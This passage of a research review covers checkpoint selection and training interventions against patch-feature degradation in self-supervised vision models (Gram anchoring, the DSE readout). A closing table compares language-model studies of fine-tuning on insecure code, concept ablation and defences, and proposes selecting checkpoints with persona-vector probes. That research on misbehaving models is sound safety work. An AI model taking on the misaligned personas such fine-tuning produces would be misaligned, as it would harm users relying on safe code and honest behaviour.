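$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \big\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \big\rVert_F^2$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the current model's patch vectors for one image, scaled to length 1, and the rows of $X_G$ are the teacher's. Each product $XX^{\top}$ is a table of similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss preserves these similarities without fixing the vectors themselves. For instance, applying the same rotation $Q$ to all of the model's vectors leaves the loss unchanged, because $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top} = XX^{\top}$.

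Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million steps of ordinary training. The segmentation score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error, lower is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
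| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

The segmentation score rose by 5.4 points and ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2. Most of the improvement on patch-level tasks came within 10,000 steps, and ordinary training had been making segmentation worse, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Checkpoint selection still mattered, because the developer has to choose the teacher. Teachers from steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well, but one from step 1,000,000 gave worse results. A developer selecting by ImageNet accuracy would have chosen that late teacher. *HERO* (2026), on a model for microscope images of tissue, likewise uses a checkpoint from before the patch features degraded. The effect may vary, though. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports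 that a variant of the method improved matching of image parts in a smaller model but not consistently in a larger one.

### A readout used for both selection and training

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found the same decline in patch-level performance across 16 training methods. They then used one readout both to select checkpoints and as an extra term in the loss. The readout needs no labels or trained probe:

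$$\text{DSE} = M_{\text{inter}} - M_{\text{intra}} + \lambda M_{\text{dim}}$$

The researchers sort the patch vectors into clusters. $M_{\text{inter}}$ measures how far vectors lie from the centre of the nearest other cluster, $M_{\text{intra}}$ measures how spread out each cluster is, and $M_{\text{dim}}$ estimates how many directions the vectors occupy.

A simpler readout, counting how many vectors are closer to their own cluster's centre than to any other, could not have distinguished between checkpoints. The clustering method assigns every vector to its nearest centre, so every checkpoint would get a perfect score. Existing readouts designed for whole-image tasks correlated negatively with patch-level performance, so selecting by them would have tended to favour worse checkpoints.

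In a study by Dai and colleagues, selecting checkpoints by DSE improved segmentation by 3.0 points on average. The method keeps up to three checkpoints where the readout peaks, so a developer who wants a single model still has to choose among them. Adding DSE to the loss also consistently reduced the decline over training. The study reports the gap between the best and last checkpoints as well, so it covers selection by the readout, selection by actual performance, and an intervention during training.

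### Arms missing from the comparisons

The other studies leave out at least one of these arms:

| Study | Choice among ordinary checkpoints | Oracle pick | Intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | By behaviour | Approximate | Lower learning rate, on another model |
| kh4dien and colleagues | Shorter runs, no readout | None | Concept ablation |
| Kaczér and colleagues | None | None | Five defences |
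| Siméoni and colleagues | None, but ImageNet accuracy implies the last | Visible in the training curves | Gram anchoring |
| Dai and colleagues | By DSE | Best checkpoint | DSE in the loss |

None of the language-model studies in the table selects a checkpoint with a probe. They can show that an intervention beats the final checkpoint or, for concept ablation, a series of shorter runs, but not how much of that advantage a probe could have recovered by selecting a checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein's seven runs on insecure code would be well suited to measuring this, because most of them contain a checkpoint worth selecting. A developer could score every checkpoint with a persona vector fixed in advance, then use prompts that played no part in the selection to compare the selected checkpoint with the average checkpoint, the best one and a model trained with one of the defences.
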